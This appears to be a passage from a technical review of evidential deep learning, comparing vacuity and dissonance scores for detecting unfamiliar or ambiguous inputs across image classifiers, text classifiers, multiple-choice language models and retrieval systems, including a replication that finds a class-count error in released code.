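Hu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, replaced the hand-picked OOD photographs with artificial ones. Their method, WENN, combines an evidential network with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator scores how real they look. WENN uses the Wasserstein version, whose discriminator also estimates the distance between the generated and real images.

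The classifier minimises

L_sq − β · vac(generated images)

and the generator maximises

D(generated images) + β · vac(generated images)

where D is the discriminator's score and β is 0.1. The first term of the generator's objective pulls its images towards the familiar ones, and the second pulls them towards regions where the classifier has little evidence. Training alternates between the networks:

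1. Train the evidential network on the familiar images until it classifies them well.
2. Update the discriminator twice, on batches of 256 real and 256 generated images, and estimate the distance between the two sets.
3. Update the generator once, to raise the discriminator's score and the classifier's vacuity.
4. Update the classifier once, to reduce its error on familiar images and raise its vacuity on generated ones.
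5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the distance stops changing.

The first generated images are poor and far from the photographs, and later ones come closer. The classifier therefore trains on unfamiliar images at a range of distances, which Hu and colleagues consider important because they found near and distant examples equally useful. They stop training once the distance levels off, because further training on near examples might undo what the classifier learned from the distant ones.

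Even if the generator improves until its images are hard to tell from familiar ones, the weights in the loss make the classifier unlikely to withhold evidence from both. In a ten-class problem, giving no evidence for a familiar image adds about 0.98 to the loss in squared error, while giving none for a generated image reduces the loss by only 0.1. When an image could be either, providing evidence therefore gives a lower expected loss unless the image is much more likely to be generated than familiar.

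One aim of Hu and colleagues is high dissonance at class boundaries, but their loss has no term for it. The loss also leaves out the standard penalty on evidence for wrong classes, and this omission probably matters more. Without that penalty, the squared error for a picture like the cat-and-dog look-alike is slightly lower when evidence conflicts than when it is missing. WENN can therefore encourage missing evidence on generated images without also encouraging it on ambiguous familiar ones.

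### Three overlapping classes

Hu and colleagues first tested WENN on points in a plane, drawn from three Gaussian distributions whose centres were equally far apart. Each had a variance of 4, so the classes overlapped heavily. The classifier was a small network with two hidden layers of 500 units.

Entropy was high both where the classes overlapped and far from all the training points, so it did not separate these two regions. The vacuity and dissonance maps did. Dissonance was high along the boundaries between classes, while vacuity was low wherever there was training data, including the overlaps, and high elsewhere.

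This is the most direct demonstration of the theory on a trained network, because a point in the middle could have come from any of the three distributions, and more training data would not change that. It is also an easy case, because a generator can surround three clusters in a plane with artificial points. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a picture can be unfamiliar in far more ways.

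### Misclassified photographs

For photographs, Hu and colleagues used the same five familiar classes from CIFAR-10 and treated the other five as OOD. They compared the score distributions for three groups: familiar images the network classified correctly, familiar images it misclassified, and unfamiliar images.

WENN's scores followed the predicted pattern on real photographs. Misclassified images had high dissonance and extremely low vacuity, so vacuity does not simply rise whenever the network makes a mistake. Unfamiliar images had high vacuity. Entropy was medium for familiar images near a class boundary. An ordinary evidential network, scored by entropy, was about as uncertain on the familiar images it misclassified as on unfamiliar ones.

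Misclassified images are a poor substitute for ambiguous ones. Some are clear images that the network got wrong for another reason, such as the animal being at an odd angle. The group also leaves out many ambiguous images, because if an image fits two classes equally well, the network should still get it right about half the time. Labels from many annotators would identify the ambiguous images better. The results support using dissonance to find likely errors, but they are weaker evidence that it finds images that fit two classes.

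Hu and colleagues also altered CIFAR-10 images with a method that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Even small changes reduced WENN's accuracy to chance while raising its entropy to the maximum. The network was at least uncertain when it failed, but we can't tell from entropy alone whether the alterations removed evidence or made it conflict.

### How much of the gain comes from vacuity

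The main OOD test covered eleven pairs of datasets, and the table gives the AUROC in percent for five of them. The last column gives the best result among other researchers' methods. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary evidential network, entropy | WENN, entropy | WENN, vacuity | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 75.0 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 92.5 |
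| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 78.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 64.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 87.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 96.7 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.9 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

CIFAR-100 is the hardest test for a CIFAR-10 classifier, since it contains the same kind of small colour photographs but different classes. Replacing the ordinary evidential network with WENN raises the AUROC of entropy by 23.6 points. Using vacuity instead of entropy with WENN adds another 0.9 points, and no more than that on any of the eleven pairs. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training on generated images rather than from the choice of score.

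Entropy does so well here because high vacuity raises it. In a ten-class problem, an image with a vacuity of 0.5 has an entropy of at least 0.73, even if all of its evidence supports one class. A familiar image with strong, equal evidence for two classes has an entropy of only about 0.30, so entropy can usually rank the two correctly. With three classes, as in the Gaussian experiment, the corresponding values are 0.79 and 0.63, and a three-way tie brings entropy to 1. Confusing ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones, the problem that motivates the use of vacuity, is thus less serious on CIFAR-10 than the Gaussian maps suggest, provided that most ambiguous images lie between only two classes.

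Hu and colleagues' table doesn't include vacuity for the ordinary network, but later work gives a rough idea of how it performs. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a standard evidential network on CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 79.5 with vacuity. Ray's version of CIFAR-100 was easier because it left out classes that resemble CIFAR-10's animals, such as foxes and bears. Vacuity without special training therefore seems to fall far short of 99.5.

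### Dissonance as a score for unfamiliar images

Hu and colleagues' table also leaves out dissonance, so it cannot show how much worse dissonance would have been at finding unfamiliar images. Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They taught a network the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, 10 or 20 at a time. After each step, they counted the classes learned so far as familiar and the rest as OOD. They stored only 20 images of each old class, so the network partly forgot those classes as it learned new ones.

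| Classes per step | Dissonance | Vacuity | Best competing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.7 | 64.4 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 57.0 | 72.4 | 67.2 |

These AUROC values are averages over the steps. Dissonance is only a little better than chance. With 20 classes per step, a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepts 96% of unfamiliar images when applied to dissonance, and 76% when applied to vacuity.

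Average dissonance was low for the newest classes, highest for the old ones and slightly lower for those the network had not yet learned. Because the unfamiliar images fell in the middle, neither high nor low dissonance could identify them. The high values for old classes seem to come from forgetting, as new classes gain evidence on images that the network once recognised. They also show that pictures need not be ambiguous to produce conflicting evidence.

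Aguilar and colleagues then combined the scores to separate the old classes from the unfamiliar ones:

β · vacuity + (1 − β) · (1 − dissonance)

Some weights, such as β = 0.3, did better than vacuity alone. Low dissonance counts here as a sign that an image is unfamiliar, as the theory predicts. But the weight came from trying different values on the same comparison, so the benefit may be smaller on new data.

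### Comparison with results from 2026

WENN's 99.5 on CIFAR-100 still looks remarkably high, even though image classifiers have improved since 2021. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared recent evidential networks on the same pair of datasets, using a larger architecture than WENN's. The standard version had an AUROC of 82.6, and their own version, VI-EDL, had the highest at 87.6. VI-EDL penalises evidence for every class, including the correct one, and limits how much evidence any image can receive. Without these two changes, its AUROC was 61.8, another sign that training matters more than the formula for the score.

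Other methods do somewhat better. Ray's method, GOEN, reached 90.8 on the easier version of CIFAR-100 by combining entropy with measures of how far an image's features lie from those of each class. *TINS* (2026) reached 92.3 on the full version. It builds on CLIP, a large network trained on images and their captions, and adapts its description of unfamiliar images during testing. *VOLTA* (2026) reports lower values, between 80.2 and 86.1, for its own method and two strong competitors.

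Training on substitute OOD images remains common. *GEODE* (2026) lists both synthetic outliers and real auxiliary images among the main training approaches in OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection. The best-known method with real images is outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give every class equal probability on those images. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that outlier exposure averages an AUROC of 94.8 on the benchmark's harder OOD sets for CIFAR-10, which are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, 2026). The improved version in *AOE*, which keeps some information about which familiar classes an outlier resembles, reaches 95.6.

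| Method | AUROC | Unfamiliar images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential network | 82.6 | CIFAR-100 | Tang and colleagues |
| VI-EDL | 87.6 | CIFAR-100 | Tang and colleagues |
| GOEN | 90.8 | Half of CIFAR-100's classes | Ray |
| CLIP-based detector | 92.3 | CIFAR-100 | *TINS* |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | Wan and colleagues |
| AOE | 95.6 | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | Wan and colleagues |
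| WENN, vacuity | 99.5 | CIFAR-100 | Hu and colleagues |

The architectures and test sets differ, so small gaps in this table mean little, but the gap between WENN and the rest is large. WENN's AUROC of 99.5 corresponds to about a ninth as many ranking errors as an AUROC of 95.6, and WENN achieved it with a small network and no real OOD images. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, outlier exposure scored 86.0, almost nine points below its average in the later work.

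Hu and colleagues released their code, but no independent group appears to have published a replication. They also report tuning WENN's settings for both OOD detection and accuracy. If the test sets were used in that tuning, the 99.5 would be too optimistic. This problem affects the comparison between WENN's own scores less, because they all come from the same network. The finding that vacuity slightly beats entropy on that network therefore seems more trustworthy than the absolute values.

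Large pretrained networks do reach similar values. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) reports many AUROCs in the high 90s on OpenOOD with such networks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures how far an image's features lie from those of the familiar images. With features from DINOv3, a family of large image networks, this distance gave an AUROC close to 100 on most pairs of datasets and above 86 on all. The method uses neither class labels nor evidence, so someone who only wants to reject unfamiliar pictures may have little need for an evidential network.

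A network that scores well on one kind of unfamiliar image can also fail on another. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, a standard evidential network trained on blood-cell images had an AUROC of 15.3 when the unfamiliar images were organ scans, because it usually gave the scans more evidence than the blood cells. VI-EDL raised the AUROC to 77.5. Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to medical images that produce unusually large feature values, which an ordinary last layer turns into large amounts of evidence.

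### Limits of substitute images

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes may never learn the features it needs for OOD detection. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. A score based on distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

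Substitute OOD images can supply the missing features, but only if they resemble the images that arrive later. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The earlier artificial plane shows the same weakness, since vacuity stayed low at its top and sides. WENN's generator is meant to fill such gaps. Its CIFAR-100 results would be strong evidence that it can, if others could reproduce them.

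WENN's training may also lower its accuracy on familiar classes. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure did this to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and that accuracy fell by more than 10% when the pictures differed in style or quality from the training data. A network trained to assign little evidence to anything unusual might reject a blurred photograph of a cat, even if cats are one of its classes. Outlier exposure trains for high entropy instead of high vacuity, so the drop in accuracy could be different for WENN.

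Li and colleagues' test on ambiguous photographs comes closest to testing the distinction that vacuity and dissonance are supposed to make, between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these pictures and compared them with OOD images. Scores based on a classifier's outputs separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%, because the pictures with objects from several classes also had high uncertainty.

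The scores they examined include the energy score, which depends on the sum of the exponentiated class scores. In an evidential network that uses the exponential to produce evidence, this sum is the total evidence, so the energy score would rank images exactly as vacuity does. This need not be true in an ordinary softmax network, so the poor result doesn't show how well vacuity from a network like WENN would separate the two groups.

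## Text classifiers and language models answering multiple-choice questions

Substitute OOD inputs are harder to make for text than for images, because a generator can change pixels by tiny amounts but can't do the same to words. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, Hu and Khan combined real text from another source with artificial points in the vector space that a network uses to represent words. Their classifier has the same aims as WENN, which Hu had also worked on.

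Their example is a classifier of restaurant reviews. A review that calls the restaurant bad but the food acceptable for the price corresponds to the cat-and-dog look-alike, and the sentence "Deep learning is data hungry" corresponds to the car.

### Training with outlier texts

The loss adds three vacuity terms to the squared error of Sensoy and colleagues:

L = L_sq + β_in · vac(familiar texts) − β_out · vac(outlier texts) − β_art · vac(artificial samples)

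The outlier texts are sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Strings of random words did not help, perhaps because they have no meaning for the network to pick up. Each artificial sample starts from the embedding of a familiar text, which is the list of numbers that represents its words:

1. Add a random amount between −0.01 and 0.01 to each number.
2. Find the direction in which each number would have to move to increase the classification loss.
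3. Move each number by 0.01 in that direction, then cut the changes back so that the largest is 0.01.
4. Train the network to give the result high vacuity.

The value 0.01 worked best in all the experiments. Samples closer to the real texts may reduce confidence in familiar inputs, and samples further away had little effect.

Hu and Khan trained classifiers on three collections: 20 Newsgroups (news articles on 20 topics), TREC (questions of 50 types) and SST (film reviews labelled by sentiment). The OOD texts came from five other sources: SNLI (short sentences written for a test of logical inference), IMDB film reviews, image captions, the translation dataset WMT16, and Yelp restaurant reviews. The table gives the average percentage AUROC over these five sources for classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language network.

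| Familiar texts | Softmax network | Outlier exposure | Evidential, no OOD training | Evidential, outlier texts | Evidential, artificial samples | Evidential, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 91.8 | 98.6 | 68.9 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 99.7 |
| TREC | 63.5 | 95.3 | 68.3 | 99.5 | 82.7 | 99.4 |
| SST | 75.6 | 86.7 | 69.0 | 87.8 | 89.5 | 91.9 |

The score is the highest class probability for the two softmax networks, entropy for the evidential network without OOD training, and vacuity for the other three.

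Evidential training alone did not help much, and on 20 Newsgroups it did 23 points worse than an ordinary softmax network. Most of the improvement came from the outlier texts, just as most of WENN's came from generated images. Outlier exposure used the same Wikipedia sentences, so the fairest comparison is with the evidential network whose only outlier texts were those sentences. That network leads by 0.5, 4.2 and 1.1 points. The evidential loss and vacuity could each account for part of that lead, because both changed at once. With a smaller recurrent network in place of BERT, the leads were 0.3, 0.1 and 3.8 points.

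The artificial samples helped most when the unfamiliar texts resembled the familiar ones. They raised the SST classifier's AUROC on IMDB from 63.1 to 95.9. But both collections contain film reviews, and the classifier could probably have judged the sentiment of many IMDB reviews correctly. A high AUROC here means the network rejects such reviews, which a user may not want. On WMT16, the SST classifier trained with both kinds of substitute reached only 77.2, below outlier exposure (81.2) and even the ordinary softmax network (79.2).

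Hu and Khan report no AUROC for dissonance, but they use boxplots to compare the scores of correctly classified and misclassified familiar texts. Misclassified texts had higher dissonance but low vacuity, whereas the entropy of the competing networks was high for both misclassified and unfamiliar texts. This matches WENN's results on photographs. However, the plots show the square root of dissonance, which makes small values look larger (0.04 becomes 0.2). The plots support the direction of the effect but don't show how well dissonance would detect misclassified texts.

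### Answer letters as classes

A large language model has no fixed list of classes. It produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a token can be a word, part of a word or a single letter. Multiple-choice questions make it possible to treat the model as a classifier. The prompt contains a question and its lettered options and ends just before the answer, and the procedure is then:

1. Take the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.
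2. Pass the four scores through softplus to get evidence.
3. Compute the Dirichlet parameters, belief masses and vacuity as for any evidential network.
4. Train a small set of added weights with the evidential loss, using the correct letter as the label.

*Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) extends evidential training with a method called IB-EDL, which adds noise to the scores during training and penalises large ones so that the model cannot accumulate evidence without limit. The main aim is calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for the model Llama3-8B was 10.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 8.3 with standard evidential training and 2.3 with IB-EDL. But on SciQ,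 another set of science questions, standard evidential training widened the gap from 5.7 to 11.1 points.

Unlike a class such as "cat" in the earlier experiments, which means the same thing for every photograph, the class "B" stands for a different answer in each multiple-choice question. The number of options can also vary, so the number of classes K depends on the question rather than the model.

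### A fifth class that did not exist

Li and colleagues also used vacuity to detect unfamiliar questions, and reported AUROC values between 85 and 95 for Llama3-8B with IB-EDL. McNamara came close to these values with the released code, but not with an independent implementation. The difference came from a setting in the released code that gave four classes to the familiar questions, from OpenBookQA, and five to the unfamiliar ones.

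For two of the unfamiliar sets, ARC-E and ARC-C (easier and harder school science questions), the five-class setting was wrong. Of their 7,787 questions, 7,750 have four options and only 15 have five. The setting seems to come from the code for an older method, Laplace-LoRA, and at least one later method inherited it too. A third set, CommonsenseQA, has five options, so McNamara matched the counts by removing the questions whose correct answer was E. Removing them also changes the test set, so the CommonsenseQA result is harder to interpret than the others. MMLU Math, a set of school and university mathematics questions, has four options and had the correct setting in the original code. McNamara scored it with five classes only as a check.

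The table gives the AUROC of vacuity, in percent, from the original code. The familiar questions have four classes throughout.

| Unfamiliar questions | Standard, five classes | Standard, four classes | IB-EDL, five classes | IB-EDL, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 85.5 | 54.6 | 96.1 | 59.6 |
| ARC-C | 86.6 | 60.1 | 96.7 | 67.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 87.3 | 65.0 | 94.1 | 59.7 |
| MMLU Math | 95.1 | 91.8 | 97.9 | 86.5 |

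On ARC-E, the result for standard evidential training drops from good to barely above chance, although both columns use the same trained model. On MMLU Math, it stays at 91.8. The error also hid the difference between the datasets, because all four datasets look easy to detect when five classes are used.

Dividing entropy by its maximum does not remove the problem, because the fifth class in the original code contains the model's evidence for the letter E, which also changes the probabilities. When the class counts matched, the AUROC of normalised entropy on ARC-E fell from 82.7 to 54.7.

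The corrected values do not prove that vacuity fails on ARC-E. McNamara points out that one set of school science questions may hardly be out of distribution for a model trained on another. Results for a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, suggest that vacuity here reflects difficulty more than unfamiliarity. With standard training and matched classes, vacuity's AUROC was 88.1 on MMLU Math but 37.6 on ARC-E, so the unfamiliar but easy science questions usually got more evidence than the familiar ones. The evidential loss should produce this pattern, since it rewards a lack of evidence on questions the model cannot answer. Each of these values comes from a single training run, and McNamara's two implementations of IB-EDL differed by 14 points on MMLU Math.

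### Why matching the classes preserves the ranking by vacuity

McNamara proves two propositions. The first concerns adding m classes with no evidence to every input. Each new class adds 1 to the sum S, so vacuity changes from u = K/S to

u′ = (K + m) / (S + m) = u(K + m) / (K + mu)

This new value always rises with the old one, and the formula is the same for every input. The inputs therefore stay in the same order, which leaves the AUROC unchanged.

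The second proposition covers the case where K rises only for the unfamiliar inputs. If S stays fixed, their vacuity is multiplied by K_OOD / K_ID, while the vacuity of the familiar inputs doesn't change. The factor is 1.25 when the unfamiliar inputs have five classes and the familiar ones have four.

Suppose that a familiar question has 6 units of evidence in total and an unfamiliar one has 7. With four classes, their sums are 10 and 11:

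| Scoring | Vacuity, familiar question | Vacuity, unfamiliar question |
|---|---|---|
| Four classes for both | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| A fifth, empty class for both | 5/11 = 0.45 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| K = 5 for the unfamiliar question only | 4/10 = 0.40 | 5/11 = 0.45 |

The first two rows rank the questions wrongly because the model has slightly more evidence for the unfamiliar one. The third row ranks them correctly, but only because it gives the unfamiliar question an extra class, so whoever runs the test must already know which question is unfamiliar. The third row also doesn't describe a valid opinion, since the unfamiliar question's belief masses and vacuity add up to 12/11 instead of 1.

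McNamara measures the effect with OpenBookQA as the familiar set and ARC-C as the unfamiliar one. With four classes for both, the AUROC is 58.1. Adding one empty class to only the unfamiliar questions raises it to 85.1, and adding four raises it to 92.6. When the familiar questions get the same extra classes, the AUROC stays at 58.1.

The fifth class in the original code was not empty, so neither proposition describes it exactly. The extra class raises an input's vacuity whenever that class's Dirichlet parameter is below the average of the other four. For the unfamiliar question in the example, this happens when there are less than 1.75 units of evidence for the letter E. A model trained only on questions with options A to D will probably keep the evidence for E below such a limit most of the time.

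### Why matching does not preserve the ranking by dissonance

The first proposition does not carry over to dissonance. Adding m empty classes to an input has these effects:

1. S becomes S + m, while the evidence for the original classes stays the same.
2. Each belief mass changes from e_k / S to e_k / (S + m), which multiplies it by S / (S + m).
3. The balance between two classes depends only on the ratio of their belief masses, so it does not change.
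4. The weighted average of each class's balances does not change either, because the factor cancels and an empty class has no weight.
5. Dissonance is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by a belief mass, so

diss′ = diss · S / (S + m)

The factor depends on S, which differs between inputs. One extra class takes 9% off the dissonance of an input with S = 10, but only 1% if S = 100. An input with little evidence can therefore fall below one with more:

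| Evidence | Vacuity, four classes | Vacuity, five classes | Dissonance, four classes | Dissonance, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.600 | 0.545 |
| (68, 28, 0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.560 | 0.554 |

The first input has more dissonance than the second with four classes, but less with five. Their order by vacuity stays the same. Adding the same number of classes to every input can therefore change the AUROC for dissonance, even though both groups are treated the same.

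Two inputs can swap places in the ranking only if the one with lower dissonance has more evidence. The change is small when every input has plenty of evidence and only one or two classes are added, but it grows with the number of added classes, m. If m is very large, the ranking depends on S · diss, the total evidence multiplied by its evenness. Dissonance then measures the amount of conflicting evidence, so a perfectly even split of a few units ranks low.

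An uneven class count would also bias the results in the theory's favor. Adding empty classes only to the unfamiliar inputs raises their vacuity and lowers their dissonance, which would produce the expected OOD pattern without any change in the model's evidence.

Both effects come from the convention of setting the prior weight equal to the number of classes. If the prior weight were constant, adding a class with no evidence would not change S or either score. But the network would have to be trained with that weight, and real answer options do receive evidence, so a plausible fifth option may create a new conflict. McNamara recommends reporting the number of classes for both groups and treating any comparison as uninterpretable if the numbers differ. This seems right for dissonance too.

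### Dissonance in language models

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have calculated dissonance for a language model. *Confident but Conflicted*, a 2026 paper on language models, uses the word in its psychological sense, cognitive dissonance. Calculating dissonance between answers would be easy because it requires just the evidence for the four answer letters, but McNamara measured only vacuity, entropy and the highest expected probability.

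Those results do allow a guess about dissonance. If one letter has all the evidence, its expected probability is

p_max = 1 − (K − 1)u / K

so vacuity and the highest probability rank the questions identically. With standard evidential training and matched classes, the AUROCs of these two scores differed by less than one point in all twelve of McNamara's comparisons. This is what one would see if the model rarely gave much evidence to a second letter, in which case dissonance would be close to 0 for most questions. The penalty on evidence for wrong classes could explain it.

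IB-EDL behaved differently on MMLU Math:

| Model and code | Vacuity | Highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original code | 86.5 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama3-8B, McNamara's code | 72.3 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, McNamara's code | 71.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

Vacuity was the worst of the three scores, by up to 21 points, although the graph and image experiments had favoured it. The highest probability equals the leading letter's belief mass plus a quarter of the vacuity. If this probability separates the mathematics questions from the familiar ones much better than vacuity, then how the evidence is divided among the letters must carry much of the information. The model seems to have spread its evidence over several letters on the mathematics questions, so they may well have had higher dissonance than the familiar ones. IB-EDL's loss has no separate penalty on evidence for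 wrong answers, which may be why training did not remove this conflict. Confirming the higher dissonance would require calculating it directly.

Another approach reads evidence from an ordinary language model without evidential training. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) takes the tokens with the largest raw scores and uses those scores as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. It computes expected entropy and a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but not dissonance. Dissonance would probably be a poor score here because nearly every token could look conflicted. For example, two tokens with raw scores of 20 and 18 have a balance of 0.95, almost an even split, while softmax gives the first a probability of 88%.

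Most of the related work measures conflict between sources. Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EvidentialRAG*, study systems that retrieve passages from documents before a language model answers a question. They use Llama-3-8B to assign evidence to each candidate answer, separately for every passage, and turn it into belief masses and vacuity in the usual way. The conflict between passages a and b is then

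C = Σ_{r≠s} b_r(a) · b_s(b)

which adds up the products of their beliefs in incompatible answers. Suppose that two passages give different dates for an event, and that each has a belief of 0.8 in its own date and a vacuity of 0.2. Their conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In its strictest setting, the method moves all of this conflict into the uncertainty mass of the combined opinion:

| Way of combining the passages | Belief in each date | Vacuity | Dissonance |
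|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict moved into uncertainty | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Evidence added together | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

The second row adds the 8 units of evidence behind each passage's belief, which keeps the disagreement visible as dissonance. The first row makes the disagreement look mostly like missing evidence. That may be acceptable for a system that only has to decide how cautious to be, but two contradictory passages call for a different reply from two irrelevant ones. The combined uncertainty is therefore not enough by itself, and the method also passes a summary of the evidence to the model that writes the answer.

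Hossain and colleagues report that, on a set of ambiguous questions, false statements fell to an estimated 34.8%, from 45.3% with an earlier method for handling poor retrieval. The share of conflicts resolved rose from 35.2% to 51.2%. These figures compare whole systems, so they are weak evidence about the measure of conflict itself.

*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) also turns conflict, here between parts of one network, into vacuity, and finds that vacuity rises on sentence pairs that people label differently. For models that take both images and text, *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict* (2025) and *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) use the conflict term from Dempster's rule for combining evidence. The second also measures ignorance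 separately, so its two scores are the closest counterpart to vacuity and dissonance in these models. But Dempster's term measures conflict between two bodies of evidence, while dissonance measures it within one. If two sources each split their belief evenly between the same two answers, Dempster's term is above zero even though the sources agree completely.

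## Maps of conflicting evidence within single images

Dissonance is one number for a whole input, so it doesn't show which part of an image causes the conflict. Jeong and colleagues, who include Jøsang, Cho and Chen from the 2018 paper that defined dissonance, try to locate the conflict with their Uncertainty Activation Map. For each image, it produces one map of missing evidence (vacuity) and one of conflicting evidence (dissonance). Earlier methods, such as that of *Gradient Based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), map the sources of a network's uncertainty but do not separate the two. *Towards Explainable Computer Vision Methods via Uncertainty Activation Map* (2023) describes a different method with the same name.

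### Attribution maps and the vacuity map

The method starts from attribution maps, which give each pixel a number for how much it matters to one of the network's outputs. Jeong and colleagues mainly use FullGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) introduced in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. In a network of ReLU units, each output f is exactly

f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_j c_j · ∂f/∂c_j

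where x_i are the pixel values and c_j are the biases, constants that the network's units add to their inputs. To turn this into a map, FullGrad ignores the signs of the terms, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and adds them up across the layers.

The rescaled map no longer adds up to the output, and Srinivas and Fleuret call it approximate. Jeong and colleagues chose FullGrad for its exact decomposition, but their formulas use the rescaled maps, which don't decompose the output exactly. Ignoring signs could also cause problems, because a pixel that counts against "dog" would look the same as one that counts for it. Jeong and colleagues describe a step that would avoid this by keeping only positive contributions, but their description of it fits Grad-CAM, an older method, better than FullGrad.

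With G_k as the rescaled map for class k, the vacuity at each pixel is

u(pixel) = 1 − Σ_k b_k G_k

The belief masses b_k come from the whole image. Since G_k never exceeds 1, no pixel can have a lower vacuity than the image, and any pixel that matters to no class has a vacuity of 1. For the clear cat, with a belief of 0.98, the vacuity map is nearly the negative of the cat's attribution map. A blank wall behind the cat would therefore show high vacuity, even though the image as a whole gives the network plenty of evidence.

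### The dissonance map

The dissonance map compares classes in pairs:

1. Keep the classes whose belief mass exceeds 0.1. If fewer than two remain, set the whole map to 0.
2. For each pair of remaining classes, compute the balance between G_i and G_j at every pixel, using the formula that dissonance applies to belief masses.
3. Multiply the balance by the average of G_i and G_j, so that pixels that matter little to either class count for little.
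4. Multiply the result by w, the average belief mass of the two classes.
5. Set the result to 0 wherever either class has no attribution.
6. Average the results over all pairs.

Steps 2 and 3 simplify. Balance is twice the smaller attribution divided by the sum of the two, and the average is half that sum, so their product is just the smaller attribution. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the map is

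D(pixel) = average over pairs of w · min(G_i, G_j)

In the cat photograph from CIFAR-10, belief is 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog, so w is 0.36. With invented attributions, three pixels would give:

| Pixel | Cat attribution | Dog attribution | Balance | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Body | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The map therefore marks pixels that both classes use. Its values are not shares of the image's dissonance, and the two can even disagree about which image has more conflict:

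| Belief masses | Dissonance of the image | Highest possible map value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 and 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.09 for each of ten classes | 0.90 | 0 |

The second image has a clear winner, but its map can be brighter than the first because w averages the two beliefs without comparing them. The ten-way tie has the strongest conflict but an empty map, because no class passes the threshold. The map is best used to find where two classes overlap, after the ordinary dissonance score has shown that they conflict.

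### A cat, a statue and a brain scan

The cat photograph has a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of 0.28. The attribution map for the "cat" class concentrates on the face, while the map for the "dog" class covers the face and body. The dissonance map highlights the face and upper body, which is plausible because the two animals differ mainly in detail.

Another picture, from Imagenette, shows a parachutist above the Statue of Liberty. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten classes, which include "parachute" and "church" but not "statue". The network assigned belief 0.47 to parachute and 0.33 to church, with a dissonance of 0.65 and a vacuity of only 0.21. These values imply about 22 units of evidence for parachute and 16 for church. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the statue's vertical shape resembles a church spire.

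The statue is a counterexample to the rule that OOD inputs have high vacuity, because an unfamiliar object produced evidence for a familiar class. Its picture has lower vacuity than the ordinary cat photograph, although the two values come from different networks. Someone relying on vacuity would probably accept the picture as familiar. Someone relying on dissonance might treat it as ambiguous and take a second photograph, but neither response would add the missing class to the network's options.

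The image is not a pure counterexample, because the parachutist is familiar and the evidence for "parachute" is correct. The parachutist and the statue can appear together without contradiction, and they compete only because the network has to choose one label. A cleaner test would remove the parachutist. The network might then assign nearly all its evidence to "church", with low vacuity and low dissonance, which would make the statue harder to detect as unfamiliar.

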